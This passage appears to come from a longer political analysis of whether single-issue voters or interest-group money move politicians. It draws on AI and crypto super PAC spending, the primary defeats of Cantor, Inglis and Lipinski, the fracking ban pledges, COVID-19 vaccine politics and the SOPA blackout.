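The side that crypto and AI super PACs supported lost nine of the first 12 competitive races to be decided in November, according to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). In Ohio, crypto groups spent $40 million but failed to keep Sherrod Brown, a Democrat and longtime sceptic of the industry, out of the Senate, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026).

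Spending in most other races was small. White found that the crypto groups spread $170.5 million over 100 seats, with a median of $367,000 per seat, down from $817,000 in 2024. In 26 of those seats, they spent nearly identical amounts of about $150,000. Such similar sums suggest that the groups were not trying to tip each race. They may have wanted to build goodwill with likely winners, which would give them influence over officeholders with almost no effect on voters.

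### Telling the two apart in a given race

| What to check | Points to voters | Points to a group's money |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the advertisements | The issue itself, in messages to the whole primary electorate | Something else, with the issue kept for a targeted few |
| Source of the funds | Many small donors, including people in the district | A few companies or wealthy people |
| Candidates' own campaigns | Candidates without the group's support raise the issue too | The issue hardly appears |
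| Where the position costs votes | Wherever many people care about it | Only where the group spends |
| When politicians change position | After crowded meetings, petitions or a shift in local polls | After a group announces its budget or targets |

Comparing races where a group spends money with races where it does not is the most informative approach, but groups choose where to spend. Suppose candidates who hold a position do 6 points worse than expected in 20 primaries where a group spends against them, and no worse in 20 where it does not. The spending may have reduced their vote by 6 points, or the group may have picked opponents who were already weak. Polls taken before the first advertisement can help to distinguish these explanations. If the candidates do 6 points worse in all 40 races, pressure from voters is the better explanation.

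Advertisements that leave out a group's own issue are also hard to interpret, because voters may not care about the issue or most of them may disagree with the group. An industry that hides its identity from an unfriendly public is under pressure from voters even as it puts pressure on politicians. A group's claim of credit after a win is not evidence that it caused the win, as Bowman's defeat shows.

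Unions and gun-rights organisations are hard to classify as either voters or donors because they bring both money and members who vote. If those members turn out at a higher rate than similar voters nearby, or if support for the group's candidate rises most in the precincts where they live, at least part of the organisation's pressure comes from voters. A super PAC that gets nearly all its money from four companies has no comparable membership.

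Candidates can also turn voters against a group's spending by making the funder a campaign issue, though Axios reports mixed results. Daniel Biss and Analilia Mejia, both progressives, succeeded by focusing on AIPAC's role in their races, while Thomas Massie's attacks on pro-Israel groups did not save his seat in Kentucky. Representative Marc Veasey, a Texas Democrat, said of voters, "I don't think that many people are ... moved by it."

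The balance between the two kinds of pressure can shift as voters become familiar with an issue. Brian Gaines, a political scientist at the University of Illinois, told Brown that the public was wary of AI and cryptocurrency but did not yet know what to think. While voters are undecided, a well-funded group has little organised opinion to overcome, but a candidate who sides with it early may later have to defend that choice to primary voters who have started to care about the issue.

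## Immigration, climate and abortion: positions that became costly within one party

Three primary defeats are commonly cited as warnings in American politics. Eric Cantor of Virginia lost the Republican nomination in 2014 after showing interest in legal status for some immigrants. Bob Inglis of South Carolina lost it in 2010 after proposing a carbon tax, a charge on fossil fuels for the carbon dioxide they release. Dan Lipinski of Illinois, who opposed abortion, lost the Democratic nomination in 2020. In each case, the primary winner went on to win the seat. It is disputed whether voters rejected them over these issues.

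The margin of victory is a first check on whether an issue decided a race. If it did, enough of the winner's voters would otherwise have backed the incumbent to reverse the result.

| | Cantor, 2014 | Inglis, 2010 runoff | Lipinski, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's share against the winner's | 44.5% to 55.5% | 29.3% to 70.7% | 44% to 48% |
| Votes cast | 65,000 | 77,000 | about 110,000 |
| Votes cast as a share of the district's November vote | 27% | 36% | a little over a third |
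| Winner's voters who would have had to switch to reverse the result | 10% | 29% | 4% |

A small group could plausibly have tipped the race against Cantor or Lipinski, but it could hardly have beaten Inglis alone. A close result is also hard to attribute to one group, because anything else that moved 4% of the winner's voters could have decided the race.

### Cantor and immigration

Cantor was the House majority leader, the second-ranking Republican in the chamber, and the first person in that post to lose a primary since its creation in 1899. By late May his campaign had spent about $7.7 million, and the campaign of his opponent, the economics professor Dave Brat, had spent about $123,000. Two weeks before the vote, Cantor's own pollster had him ahead by 62% to 28%.

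Brat made immigration the central issue, accused Cantor of embracing "amnesty" and signed an anti-immigration pledge, according to the Portland Press Herald. Cantor was vulnerable to this attack. He had pushed for a Republican version of the DREAM Act, a proposal to give legal status to people brought to the country as children, according to BuzzFeed News' *Congress Won't Move On Immigration For A Long Time*. He moved sharply to the right as the primary drew near, according to Roll Call's *Eric Cantor's Defeat Was in the Immigration Tea Leaves* (2014), but he still lost.

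Two polls seemed to show that immigration was not the main cause of Cantor's defeat. Time's *Poll* reported that Basswood Research interviewed 400 primary voters and found that only 22% of those who chose Brat gave immigration as their main reason, while 77% gave other reasons, such as a belief that Cantor had lost touch with voters. Public Policy Polling surveyed 488 registered voters in the district on the night of the primary and found that 72% supported immigration reform, as did 70% of Republicans.

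Groups that wanted reform paid for both polls. Mother Jones' *Maybe Eric Cantor Didn't Lose Because of Immigration Reform After All* (2014) pointed out that registered voters are not the same people as those who vote. The wording also matters. According to the National Immigration Forum (2014), an advocacy group, Basswood asked about citizenship for immigrants who passed a criminal background check, paid a fine, learned English and waited for years. Of Brat's voters, 69% approved. Someone could support that plan and still vote against a politician they believed to be offering amnesty.

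The 22% figure also represents enough voters that they could have decided the race. It amounts to about 7,900 of Brat's 36,105 voters, and Brat won by 7,193. Cantor would have won if 3,600 of those 7,900 had voted for him instead, or if all of them had stayed at home, in which case his margin would have been about 750 votes. Some of them probably disliked Cantor for other reasons and would have backed Brat anyway. The sample included only about 220 Brat voters, so the true share could be from 17% to 27%.

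RedState (2014), a conservative site, compared the 22% with the 3% of Americans who called immigration the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll that May. The two questions differ, but the gap is what one would expect if few Americans prioritized immigration while some primary voters cared about it intensely. RedState mostly blamed the unpopularity of the party's leaders.

Voters had many reasons besides immigration to dislike Cantor. His approval rating in the district was 30%, according to Public Policy Polling results in Augusta Free Press' *Poll*. The Cook Political Report's *VA-07 Shocker* lists immigration alongside his leadership post, his unwillingness to prolong the October 2013 government shutdown, his far-fetched attacks on Brat and a clash of style with a very conservative district. Conservative activists were angry that he had strong-armed Tea Party supporters at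 party meetings, according to The Nation's *Eric Cantor Loses, and Immigration Reform Is Damaged*. Weigel (2014), in *The Real Reason Immigration Got Cantor in Trouble*, argues that Brat used immigration to illustrate a deeper disconnect between Cantor and the district. On that reading, immigration and Cantor's unpopularity are parts of one explanation, and the issue made the broader complaint easy to grasp.

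Low turnout does not by itself explain the result. About 65,000 people voted, up from 47,037 in Cantor's 2012 primary, according to Verdict (2014), a legal commentary site. Cantor's pollster, John McLaughlin, surveyed 400 participants afterwards and found that Cantor won among people who had voted in at least one of the three previous primaries, while Brat won among first-time primary voters and people who had voted in a Democratic primary (Washington Times, 2014). Virginia's primaries are open, and the Democrats held none in the district that day.

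McLaughlin had missed the margin by 45 points, so he had a reason to blame unexpected voters. The Bull Elephant, a conservative blog, found that Brat's new votes tracked support for Mitt Romney, the 2012 Republican presidential nominee, which suggests that the newcomers were mostly Republicans. Cantor also received 8,468 fewer votes than in 2012, and his total would have beaten Brat's if he had kept them. Still, if McLaughlin was even partly right, polls of regular primary voters can miss a group that turns out only when something motivates it.

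### Graham's win and what Congress did next

Senator Lindsey Graham of South Carolina, who had helped write the Senate's immigration bill, won renomination with 56% of the vote on the day Cantor lost. Representative Renee Ellmers of North Carolina had won her primary in May with 59%, against an opponent who mainly attacked her support for immigration reform. The Republican pollster Whit Ayres cited both wins as evidence that the immigration issue was not fatal, according to WNYC's *Cantor's Loss in Va. Is Immigration Issue's Death Knell or Not*.

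Graham thought the difference was clarity, and told the New York Times that a politician has to "take a firm stance one way or the other". The American Immigration Council's *What This Primary Season Teaches Politicians About Leaning-In To Immigration* makes a similar point about Cantor, who never settled on a position. The theory appeals to people who want politicians to support reform, but two winners are too few to test it well. Graham faced weak opponents. The runner-up wanted South Carolina to mint its own currency, and no opponent attacked him on immigration as zealously as Brat attacked Cantor, according to The Nation. But a divided field does not fully explain Graham's win, since he took a majority of the vote.

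The Center for American Progress Action Fund, another advocacy group, pointed out that most candidates who signed an anti-amnesty pledge that year lost their primaries. This is also weak evidence, because most challengers lose whether or not they sign a pledge.

National opinion mildly favoured immigration reform. In June 2014, PRRI found that 70% of Democrats, 61% of independents and 51% of Republicans supported a path to citizenship. Only 37% of Tea Party members did, and 30% of Republicans wanted to deport everyone living in the country illegally. A Republican who backed reform therefore had the support of about half the party but faced strong opposition from a large minority.

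Republicans in Congress immediately took the harsher lesson. Representative Phil Gingrey of Georgia told The Washington Times (2014) that legalisation had become "even more of a third rail". Before the primary, reform advocates had hoped that a big win would free Cantor to let immigration bills through. The House never voted on the Senate's bill.

Yet few House Republicans had publicly supported immigration reform in the first place. According to Roll Call, only a tiny minority had publicly endorsed the principles their leaders released in January 2014, and three had signed on to the Democrats' version of the Senate bill. Cantor's defeat probably made their existing caution safer to defend. The R Street Institute argues that members protect themselves from primary challengers by how they structure the legislative process. If a bill never reaches the floor, challengers have no vote to attack,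 so the main effect of Cantor's loss may not appear in anyone's voting record.

### Inglis and the carbon tax

Inglis proposed a carbon tax in December 2008, in an article with the economist Arthur Laffer, and introduced a bill the next year. The tax would have paid for cuts in other taxes. He was otherwise a reliable conservative, with a lifetime rating of 93 from the American Conservative Union (KPBS, 2010). Wallbank (2009), in *'Conservative' Issue For South Carolina's Inglis*, reported that he had voted with his party on 96% of the year's party-line votes and had sided with President Obama less often than Cantor had. Four challengers were running against him by then.

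In the first round of the June 2010 primary, Inglis came second of five candidates with 27% of the vote. Trey Gowdy, a local prosecutor, got 39% and then won the runoff by 41 points. About 87,000 people voted in the first round, compared with 56,000 in 2008, when Inglis won 67%. An open race for governor on the same ballot probably drew some of the extra voters. In November Gowdy won 63% of the 216,838 votes cast, according to The Green Papers' *South Carolina 2010 Midterm Election*.

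The main rival explanation for Inglis's defeat is his 2008 vote for the bank rescue, the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which lent federal money to major banks during the financial crisis. Critics called him "Bailout Bob". Kiplinger's *Next Incumbent to Go*, published the day before the runoff, described that vote as his "biggest sin" and listed climate among his lesser ones. Heimlich's *Tough Votes, Mixed Support* (2010) reported a Pew survey in which 63% of Republicans said they were less likely to vote for a candidate who had supported the rescue, compared with 49% of the public. According to The Bend Bulletin's *Challengers using TARP votes to tar incumbents* (2010), support for the rescue was an issue in the campaigns of the Republican members of Congress who had lost primaries by July 2010. Support for a carbon tax cannot explain that pattern, because among those members it was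 peculiar to Inglis.

Inglis had also opposed President Bush's 2007 troop increase in Iraq, and was one of seven House Republicans who voted to rebuke Joe Wilson, a fellow South Carolinian, for his conduct during an Obama speech. Gowdy used these breaks with the party to portray Inglis as a Washington insider who had grown too moderate, according to Roll Call's *Gowdy Crushes Inglis in S.C. Runoff* (2010).

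Inglis blamed his defeat on his climate position more than anything else. "The most enduring heresy was just saying that climate change was real," he said afterward, in an interview quoted by the Society of Environmental Journalists. By his account, voters objected to what he believed about the science, and the details of the tax hardly mattered. He had heard their objections in person, so his account deserves some weight. But he could not know how thousands of other people had weighed his record, and he later founded a campaign for conservative climate policy.

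Even if 10% of Gowdy's runoff voters had left Inglis over climate alone, Inglis would still have lost by 27 points without the issue. Several groups, each angry about a different vote, could together produce a landslide that none could have produced alone. Voters therefore rejected Inglis for his whole record, of which climate was one part.

Senator John McCain of Arizona had also voted for the rescue, and in 2008 he ran for president on a cap-and-trade plan, which would have limited emissions and let companies trade permits. J.D. Hayworth challenged him in the 2010 primary, attacked him over the rescue and lost. McCain's win doesn't show that either position was harmless, because a former presidential nominee has advantages that a House member lacks.

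Climate votes also hurt candidates outside Republican primaries. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010), a post on a political science blog, estimated that votes for cap-and-trade hurt Democrats in November 2010, especially those in vulnerable seats, while votes for the bank rescue had no effect. A Republican who dropped climate policy after 2010 might therefore have been as worried about the general election as about primary voters.

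Some prominent Republicans dropped their support for action on climate change. Tim Pawlenty had promoted cap-and-trade as governor of Minnesota, and apologised for it in a 2011 debate while seeking the presidential nomination. Newt Gingrich, another candidate, disowned a climate advertisement he had made with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Both were competing for a national primary electorate, and the party had been fighting Democrats over cap-and-trade since 2009, a year before Inglis lost, so his defeat is at most one of several reasons for the change.

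### Lipinski and abortion

Lipinski's case is the best evidence of the three that a single issue mattered, because he shifted on others. He had voted against Obama's health care law and for years opposed immigration reform and gay rights. As the threat of a primary defeat grew, he moved left on most of these issues but not on abortion, according to Vice's *One of Congress's last pro-life Democrats just lost his primary*.

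Marie Newman, a marketing executive, came within about two points of beating Rep. Dan Lipinski, an anti-abortion Democrat, in their 2018 Illinois primary. Lipinski skipped that year's March for Life, an annual anti-abortion rally, while fighting for renomination, but he was a headline speaker in 2019, according to Daily Kos' *Progressive Marie Newman unseats anti-choice Rep. Dan Lipinski in Illinois Democratic primary*. He also signed a brief asking the Supreme Court to overturn Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Newman ran again in 2020 and won 48% to 44%, according to the Cook Political Report (2020).

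Organised groups did far more here than in the other two races. NARAL, an abortion-rights group, endorsed Newman in May 2019, ten months before the vote. A super PAC tied to EMILY's List, which backs Democratic women who support abortion rights, spent about $1 million, and outside groups spent about $1.5 million in all, according to Roll Call's *Lipinski* (2020). Newman raised nearly $1.7 million and Lipinski $1.2 million, whereas in 2018 Lipinski had a large financial advantage.

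Some of this effort informed voters who already disagreed with him. Julie Marie, 54, had voted for Lipinski in the past, but she told a reporter that his stance on abortion became "a deal breaker" as she learned more about it during the campaign, the Daily Inter Lake reported. Lipinski had held that stance for many years, so the change was in what she knew about it. One voter proves little, but the swing needed was only about 2% of everyone who voted.

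Issues other than abortion could have caused that swing. Newman's supporters included the Sierra Club, a large service workers' union and Senator Bernie Sanders, none of whom focused mainly on abortion. Lipinski's television advertisements attacked her support for Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberals Win With Lipinski Loss in House As Sanders Stumbles*. Sanders lost the state's presidential primary on the same day, so general enthusiasm for left-wing candidates doesn't easily explain Newman's win.

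Two minor candidates also ran, including a former precinct captain for Lipinski's father, who had held the seat before him, according to PBS's *Progressive candidate Newman ousts Democratic incumbent in Illinois primary*. The vote was held in the first days of the coronavirus pandemic, when some election judges failed to show up, according to Roll Call's *Rep. Dan Lipinski loses primary rematch to Marie Newman in Illinois* (2020).

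In Gallup's May 2020 poll, 48% of Americans called themselves pro-choice and 46% pro-life. Democratic primary voters were much less evenly split. Hillary Clinton had won the district by 15 points in 2016, so Newman had little to fear from opponents of abortion in November.

Few Democrats in Congress still opposed abortion rights, so few were left to change position. Lipinski was one of only two in the House who regularly opposed abortion-rights bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anti-Abortion Democrat Again Tests Big Tent in House Primary*. The most visible change came in June 2019, before Lipinski lost. Joe Biden, then running for the presidential nomination, dropped his long-standing support for the Hyde Amendment, which bars most federal funding of abortion, after his rivals and abortion-rights groups criticised it. Henry Cuellar of Texas, a Democrat who also opposed abortion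 rights, kept his position. He beat a challenger from the left by about four points two weeks before Lipinski's defeat, and beat her again in 2022 by fewer than 300 votes.

### A selected sample

People explaining a famous primary defeat usually start with the loser and look back for a cause. Suppose 400 incumbents seek renomination, each has broken with the party on some issue, and six lose for unrelated reasons. A commentator could still find a break with the party in each loser's record and blame the defeat on it.

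Losing candidates' own accounts may also be unreliable, since a politician may prefer to attribute a defeat to a principle. Inglis said his position on climate hurt him most, and Lipinski emphasised the pressure he faced over abortion.

People can also draw incompatible lessons from the same defeat. In *The 2024 Primary Losers*, an analysis for the centre-left think tank Third Way, de la Fuente counts four House members who lost to challengers in 2024. De la Fuente attributes the two Democratic defeats, those of Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush, to their opposition to parts of President Biden's agenda. Other accounts credited cryptocurrency or pro-Israel spending.

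The survival of incumbents such as Graham and Cuellar does not prove that a position is safe. If two of the 20 incumbents who hold a position lose, compared with eight of the other 380, holding it goes with about five times the risk of defeat, even though 18 of the 20 survive. Judging the risk from Cantor's defeat or Graham's survival alone would therefore overstate or understate it.

Brookings (2016) selected 63 contested House primaries largely by how competitive independent analysts had rated the seats, which is one way to avoid choosing cases by their outcome. But it covered only open, competitive or potentially competitive seats, so it would have left out incumbents in safe seats, such as Cantor, Inglis and Lipinski. A study suited to those cases would start with every incumbent who held a given position a year before the primary, match each with a similar colleague who did not, and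 record changes of position and retirements as well as defeats.

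## Fracking, COVID-19 vaccines and online piracy bills in party contests

Cantor, Inglis and Lipinski all lost primaries in districts that leaned towards their parties, where the general election was unlikely to reverse the result. That condition, the sixth premise, is harder to meet for a presidential candidate or for a bill that needs votes from both parties. Disputes over fracking, COVID-19 vaccines and online piracy tested the premise in those settings before AI became a campaign issue.

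### The promise to ban fracking

Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, frees oil and gas from dense rock by forcing water, sand and chemicals underground. Drillers use it in about 95% of American wells, according to Fortune (2024). Environmental groups oppose it because they fear it will pollute groundwater and want to end fossil fuel use.

At a CNN forum in September 2019, a climate activist asked Kamala Harris, then a senator seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, to commit to a fracking ban. "There's no question I'm in favor of banning fracking," Harris replied, to applause. She said she would start with public lands and then seek legislation. Her rivals Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren also promised a national ban. They were courting young environmental voters, according to a New York Times article excerpted in SEJ's *Crucial Pennsylvania Democrats Worry Fracking Ban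 Could Sink Them*.

Promising a ban carried little risk among Democrats. Pew Research Center (2024) found that three-quarters of Democrats and people who lean Democratic opposed more fracking, while 23% favoured it. That survey came five years later, and opposing more fracking is a milder view than wanting a ban. Still, a candidate who promised a ban sided with a committed minority on an issue where most of the party leaned the same way.

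Committed opponents of a fracking ban were mostly outside the Democratic primary electorate or concentrated in a few states. Pennsylvania produces the second-most natural gas of any state and is one of the most closely contested in presidential elections. Keystone Newsroom reported that James Kunz, who ran a Pittsburgh local of the operating engineers' union, said members should either not vote or "vote for the other guy" if the nominee supported a ban. John Fetterman, then the state's lieutenant governor, and Bill Peduto, then the mayor of Pittsburgh, both Democrats, warned that the pledge could lose the party Pennsylvania and with it the presidency.

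Democratic primary voters did not insist on the pledge and nominated Joe Biden, who refused to support a ban. Harris had left the race before any state voted, so voters never had the chance to judge her pledge at the polls. She joined Biden's ticket in August 2020 and promised in that autumn's vice-presidential debate that he would not ban fracking.

### Whether the pledge cost votes

Pennsylvania polls from early 2020 did not show that a candidate who supported a fracking ban would lose the state. WHYY's *Democrats could field an anti-fracking candidate in 2020* reports that a Franklin & Marshall College poll in January found 48% of the state's voters for a ban and 39% against, while a Muhlenberg College poll in February found 38% for and 42% against. The Muhlenberg poll also had Sanders ahead of Donald Trump by 49% to 46% and Warren tied with him, although both had promised a ban.

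The 2020 election could not settle the question, because Biden opposed a ban. He won Pennsylvania and did better than Hillary Clinton had in 2016 in eight of the state's ten top gas-producing counties, according to EcoWatch's *Trump's Frack Attack Against President-Elect Biden Fails in Pennsylvania Gas Counties*. He may also have lost some votes by opposing a ban. Maya van Rossum, who heads the Delaware Riverkeeper Network, an environmental group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) that many opponents of fracking would vote for Biden anyway, but that some said they could not.

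An environmentalist who stays home takes one vote off the Democrat's margin, while a gas worker who switches to the Republican takes off two. In a general election, opponents of fracking have no better major-party candidate, so a Democrat has reason to give more weight to the gas worker.

Harris became the presidential nominee in the summer of 2024, and within days her campaign said she no longer supported a ban. In August she told CNN that the country could expand clean energy "without banning fracking", as Michigan Public (2024) reported. She also said she had made her position clear on the debate stage in 2020, according to a transcript published by Democracy Now!, but in that debate she had spoken only of what Biden would do. In September 2024 she boasted of her tie-breaking vote for a law that "opened new leases for fracking", as quoted by the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site.

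Her coalition accepted the change. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union endorsed her unanimously, and its president called the new position "a good position for the United Association", according to WHYY. Republicans kept raising her old position, and Trump's campaign ran television advertisements about the reversal.

The evidence on whether those advertisements worked is mixed. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported a mid-September 2024 poll in which likely voters in Pennsylvania trusted Trump over Harris on fracking by 49% to 41%, even though Harris led the overall race by nearly four points. Some people who planned to vote for Harris evidently did not prefer her on fracking and backed her for other reasons. Inside Climate News' *Polling Shows Pennsylvania Voters Are Divided on Fracking* reported that voters found jobs, border security, democracy, abortion and taxes more motivating than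 climate change and energy costs.

Many Pennsylvanians also had no settled view. Inside Climate News reports that 51% supported fracking, 30% opposed it and 19% were unsure. Yet polls put support for a ban above 40%, according to *Fracking's role in Pennsylvania isn't what you think* (Soraghan, 2024). If the polls are comparable, at least one in ten voters supported a ban but did not say they opposed fracking. Molly Parzen, who directs Conservation Voters of Pennsylvania, told The American Prospect that voters were not bringing up fracking and that its importance had been "blown out of proportion". Her group supports environmental candidates, so she had a reason to play the issue down.

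Berwood Yost, who runs the Franklin & Marshall poll, sees slower and greater damage to Democrats. Southwestern Pennsylvania moved towards the Republicans over many years, and Yost told World Oil, in *U.S. presidential candidate Kamala Harris' fracing flip-flop haunts her in oil-rich Pennsylvania*, that Democrats' opposition to fracking "ran counter to some of the best economic news in those counties". His poll's *Fracking and the Rightward Shift of Working Class Voters* shows that Democrats in counties with drilling are more likely than other Democrats to think its benefits outweigh its risks. But Washington County, in the heart of the gas region, had already switched to the Republican presidential candidate in 2008, when the gas boom was only beginning. Fracking is therefore very unlikely to have started the shift, though it may have deepened it.

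Trump won Pennsylvania by about two points. If slightly more than 1% of the state's voters had switched, the result would have been reversed, so almost any issue could have been decisive, even one that mattered to very few people. Polls cannot detect a group that small. The Ohio River Valley Institute's *Fracking Survey Analysis* (2024), for example, is based on interviews with 700 likely voters and has a margin of error of 3.7 points.

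A RealClearWire commentary, *Pennsylvania Came Through for American Energy* (2024), nonetheless calls energy a key factor in Trump's victory. It relies on a pro-energy group's count of 3.2 million registered voters in the state who put affordable energy first. But people can care about energy prices without having any view on fracking, and the count does not show that any of these voters changed their vote.

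Harris dropped the pledge to ban fracking when she joined Biden's ticket, and the Biden administration later oversaw a record oil boom. Pennsylvania Democrats who had won statewide, including Fetterman and Governor Josh Shapiro, promised stricter regulation and avoided talk of a ban. Politicians treated a ban as politically risky even though the state's voters were roughly split on it, which fits the earlier finding that officeholders often overestimate the risk of a position.

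Opponents can also use a pledge against a candidate who has abandoned it. Harris's clear statement on fracking was an advantage in the 2019 primary campaign because it set her apart from rivals with the same party label, but its clarity made it useful to Republicans five years later.

### Praise for the COVID-19 vaccines

The first Trump administration helped bring COVID-19 vaccines into use in under a year. On 19 December 2021, Trump told an audience in Dallas that he had received a booster shot, and some of the crowd booed, according to PBS's *Trump reveals he got COVID-19 booster shot to a booing crowd*. He waved a hand at them and said "Oh, don't, don't", The Washington Times (2021) reported. He argued that people who derided the vaccines were giving away an achievement, and said, "We should take credit for it."

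Trump attributed the booing to a small group. But his comments drew rare criticism from anti-vaccine activists, many of them ardent supporters of his, according to SBS's *Donald Trump touted COVID-19 vaccines*. He had kept a fairly low profile on vaccines for months beforehand and had released no photographs of himself getting one. He stressed that he opposed President Biden's vaccine mandates, a position that suited both sides of the party because vaccinated Republicans could oppose mandates too.

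Surveys by KFF, a health research organisation, found in autumn 2021 that about six in ten Republican adults had received at least one dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. Committed opponents were a minority, and vaccinated Republicans had little reason to vote on the issue. A politician who praised the vaccines would therefore annoy the minority and gain almost nothing from the majority, so silence was the safest choice.

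The 2024 primaries gave Republicans a chance to punish Trump for the vaccines. One of his rivals for the nomination was Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, who had asked the Florida Supreme Court in 2022 to let a grand jury investigate the vaccines' makers. Voters angry about the vaccines could have chosen DeSantis without giving up much on policy, because he agreed with Trump on most other issues. DeSantis finished about 30 percentage points behind Trump in the Iowa caucuses, the first contest, and withdrew days later.

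Despite this result, the activists had influence. They did not have the votes to replace a politician with as much personal support as former president Trump, but they made the vaccines an awkward subject for him and made praising them politically riskier for everyone with less support. Trump won the general election that November mainly by campaigning on other subjects.

### Republicans and mRNA in office

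After the election, the activists' position gained more support in government. Trump made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, his health secretary. KFF Health News' *MRNA Vaccines, Once a Trump Boast, Now Face Attacks* describes how Republicans turned in early 2025 against messenger RNA (mRNA), the technology behind the main COVID-19 vaccines. The mRNA molecule gives cells temporary instructions for making part of the virus, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky called on the Food and Drug Administration to act against mRNA vaccines immediately, and DeSantis called for a ban on mandates for them. Officials were also reconsidering a $590 million contract with Moderna for bird flu vaccines. The government later stopped endorsing COVID-19 vaccination for healthy children and pregnant women.

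Republican state legislators in Montana, New York, South Carolina and Texas sponsored bills to prohibit anyone from administering COVID-19 vaccines or other products containing mRNA, according to Bloomberg Tax's *States Echo RFK Jr. Agenda in Push for Ban on Vaccine Mandates*. Axios reported in *States push fight against mRNA vaccines* (2025) that some bills wrongly described the vaccines as gene therapy.

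Few vaccine bills become law, according to counts by the Association of Immunization Managers (AIM), which represents the officials who run vaccination programmes. AIM (2025) found 547 vaccine bills, 32 of them on mRNA vaccines, and only 33 of the total became law. Some of the bills would have made vaccines cheaper or easier to get, so the total does not measure hostility to vaccines. Lawmakers expected a wave of mRNA bills in 2026, according to Pluribus News' *mRNA vaccine skepticism sparks wave of proposed restrictions* (2025), but the number of vaccine bills of all kinds fell by about a third. Legislatures passed 54 of the 374 bills that moved between August 2025 and July 2026, and governors vetoed six (AIM, 2026). At least 48 therefore became law, more than in the previous report, although the two reports cover slightly different periods.

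Sponsoring a bill is an easy way for a legislator to please activists, who give credit for it even if the bill fails. It also carries little risk of losing in November, because more state legislators now lose in primaries than in general elections.

Passing a ban meets more resistance than introducing a bill, and some of that resistance draws on conservative arguments. When an Idaho Republican proposed barring children and pregnant women from getting mRNA vaccines for two years, the head of the state's medical association objected that this would infringe on patients' medical freedom, ArcaMax reported. Testimony submitted to the Idaho Legislature (2026) similarly objected that an mRNA bill would deny families these products "regardless of their own assessment of risk and benefit". Republicans had defended personal choice when they opposed mandates, and a ban takes that choice away from people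 who want the vaccine.

Unlike with fracking, the general election did not undo the activists' gains on COVID-19 vaccines. The issue had faded for most voters by 2024, and by 2025 those who still cared had a sympathetic health secretary. A motivated minority can fail to get its preferred nominee and still win appointments afterwards.

### The online piracy bills

In January 2012 Congress was considering two bills against online piracy. The House bill was called the Stop Online Piracy Act, or SOPA, and the Senate's version was the PROTECT IP Act, or PIPA. Both would have given prosecutors and copyright holders new tools against websites accused of piracy, and critics said they would lead to censorship. The bills began with support in both parties, and Hollywood, the recording industry and the US Chamber of Commerce backed them, according to *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere*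 (Benkler, Roberts and colleagues, 2013).

On 18 January Wikipedia and many other sites shut down for a day in protest. Several million people phoned or emailed Congress, and 4.5 million signed Google's petition, according to The Week's *After the blackouts*. ProPublica's *SOPA Opera Update* tracked members' positions before and after the protest.

| Position of members of Congress | Start of 18 January | Early on 19 January |
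|---|---|---|
| Support | 80 | 65 |
| Oppose | 31 | 101 |
| Leaning no | 0 | 41 |
| Unknown or undecided | 429 | 332 |

Most of the movement came from members who had never taken a public position. The number of undecided members fell by 97, and the number of supporters by 15. At least six co-sponsors withdrew that day, and nobody announced support. The count of supporters is probably too high, because ProPublica still listed Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland as a co-sponsor after he said he would not vote for PIPA as written. The leaders of both chambers then shelved the bills.

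Few Americans were following the dispute closely. Pew Research Center's *Cruise Ship Accident, Election Top Public's Interest* (2012) found that 7% of adults, and 23% of those under 30, followed it more closely than any other story that week, compared with 26% of adults for a cruise ship accident off Italy. Republicans were the least interested, with 11% following the protests very closely, compared with 20% of Democrats. Interest was strongest among young people and the technically minded, while Republican primary voters, who tend to be older, were among the least interested.

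Yet the Republican presidential candidates all opposed SOPA. A viewer asked about it on Twitter during a debate in South Carolina on 19 January, two days before the state's primary. According to the transcript published by CNN (2012), Newt Gingrich drew applause when he said the question was about "the economic interests of Hollywood", and he said the bill would lead to unacceptable censorship. Mitt Romney called it far too intrusive. Ron Paul said he had been the first Republican to join Democrats in opposing it, and that his party had been on the wrong side. Rick Santorum also thought the bill went too far, but argued that the government should protect American property from foreign pirates.

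E Pluribus Unum's *All Four GOP Presidential Candidates Come Out Against SOPA* (2012) asked whether Gingrich, Romney and Santorum would have given the same answers a week earlier. That is impossible to know, but of the four candidates only Paul had a record of opposition. The bills' main supporters were wealthy industries with few committed voters, and Hollywood was easy to criticize in front of a conservative audience. A Republican who opposed SOPA therefore risked almost nothing with primary voters, few of whom cared about the issue.

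### Why the protest worked without a primary defeat

Some opponents of SOPA tried to use primaries against the bill's sponsors. Erick Erickson, who ran the conservative site RedState, promised to do everything in his power to defeat Representative Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a co-sponsor whom he otherwise admired, according to Reason's *RedState's Erick Erickson Pledges to Take Out Conservatives Who Support SOPA*. Blackburn kept her seat. Techdirt's *Prominent Rightwing Blogger Promises To Work Hard* reported that Erickson also proposed a fund for challengers to the bill's sponsors in both parties, with the left choosing the Democrats' opponents and the right choosing the Republicans'.

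The clearest attempt came after the bills were dead. Reddit users set up a political committee, Test PAC, to make an example of Lamar Smith of Texas, SOPA's author, and had raised almost $10,000 by March 2012, according to Roll Call's *Internet PAC Goes After Lamar Smith* (2012). Smith raised about $1.3 million, roughly half of it from institutions that included media companies in favour of the bill, and won the May primary with 76% of the vote, Fortune's *SOPA's chief sponsor harder to defeat than SOPA was* (2012) reported. By then his spokesman had told The Daily Texan that Smith had suspended work on the bill, according to *Test PAC aims to unseat Lamar Smith* (2012). Voters who disliked SOPA had less reason to remove him once that work had stopped.

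The threats were too small and too few to explain why more than a hundred members of both parties took a position against the bills in one day. The formula for a politician who weighs voters against money explains this better. A member who opposed the bills would gain χ·Δ from people who cared but would lose the industries' goodwill, worth M. The illustrative numbers below assume that 2% of voters cared with an intensity of 5, so that Δ is 0.10, and that M was 0.05.

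| | Chance that those voters know the member's position (χ) | Gain from opposing (χ·Δ − M) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the blackout | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| After the blackout | 0.8 | 0.03 |

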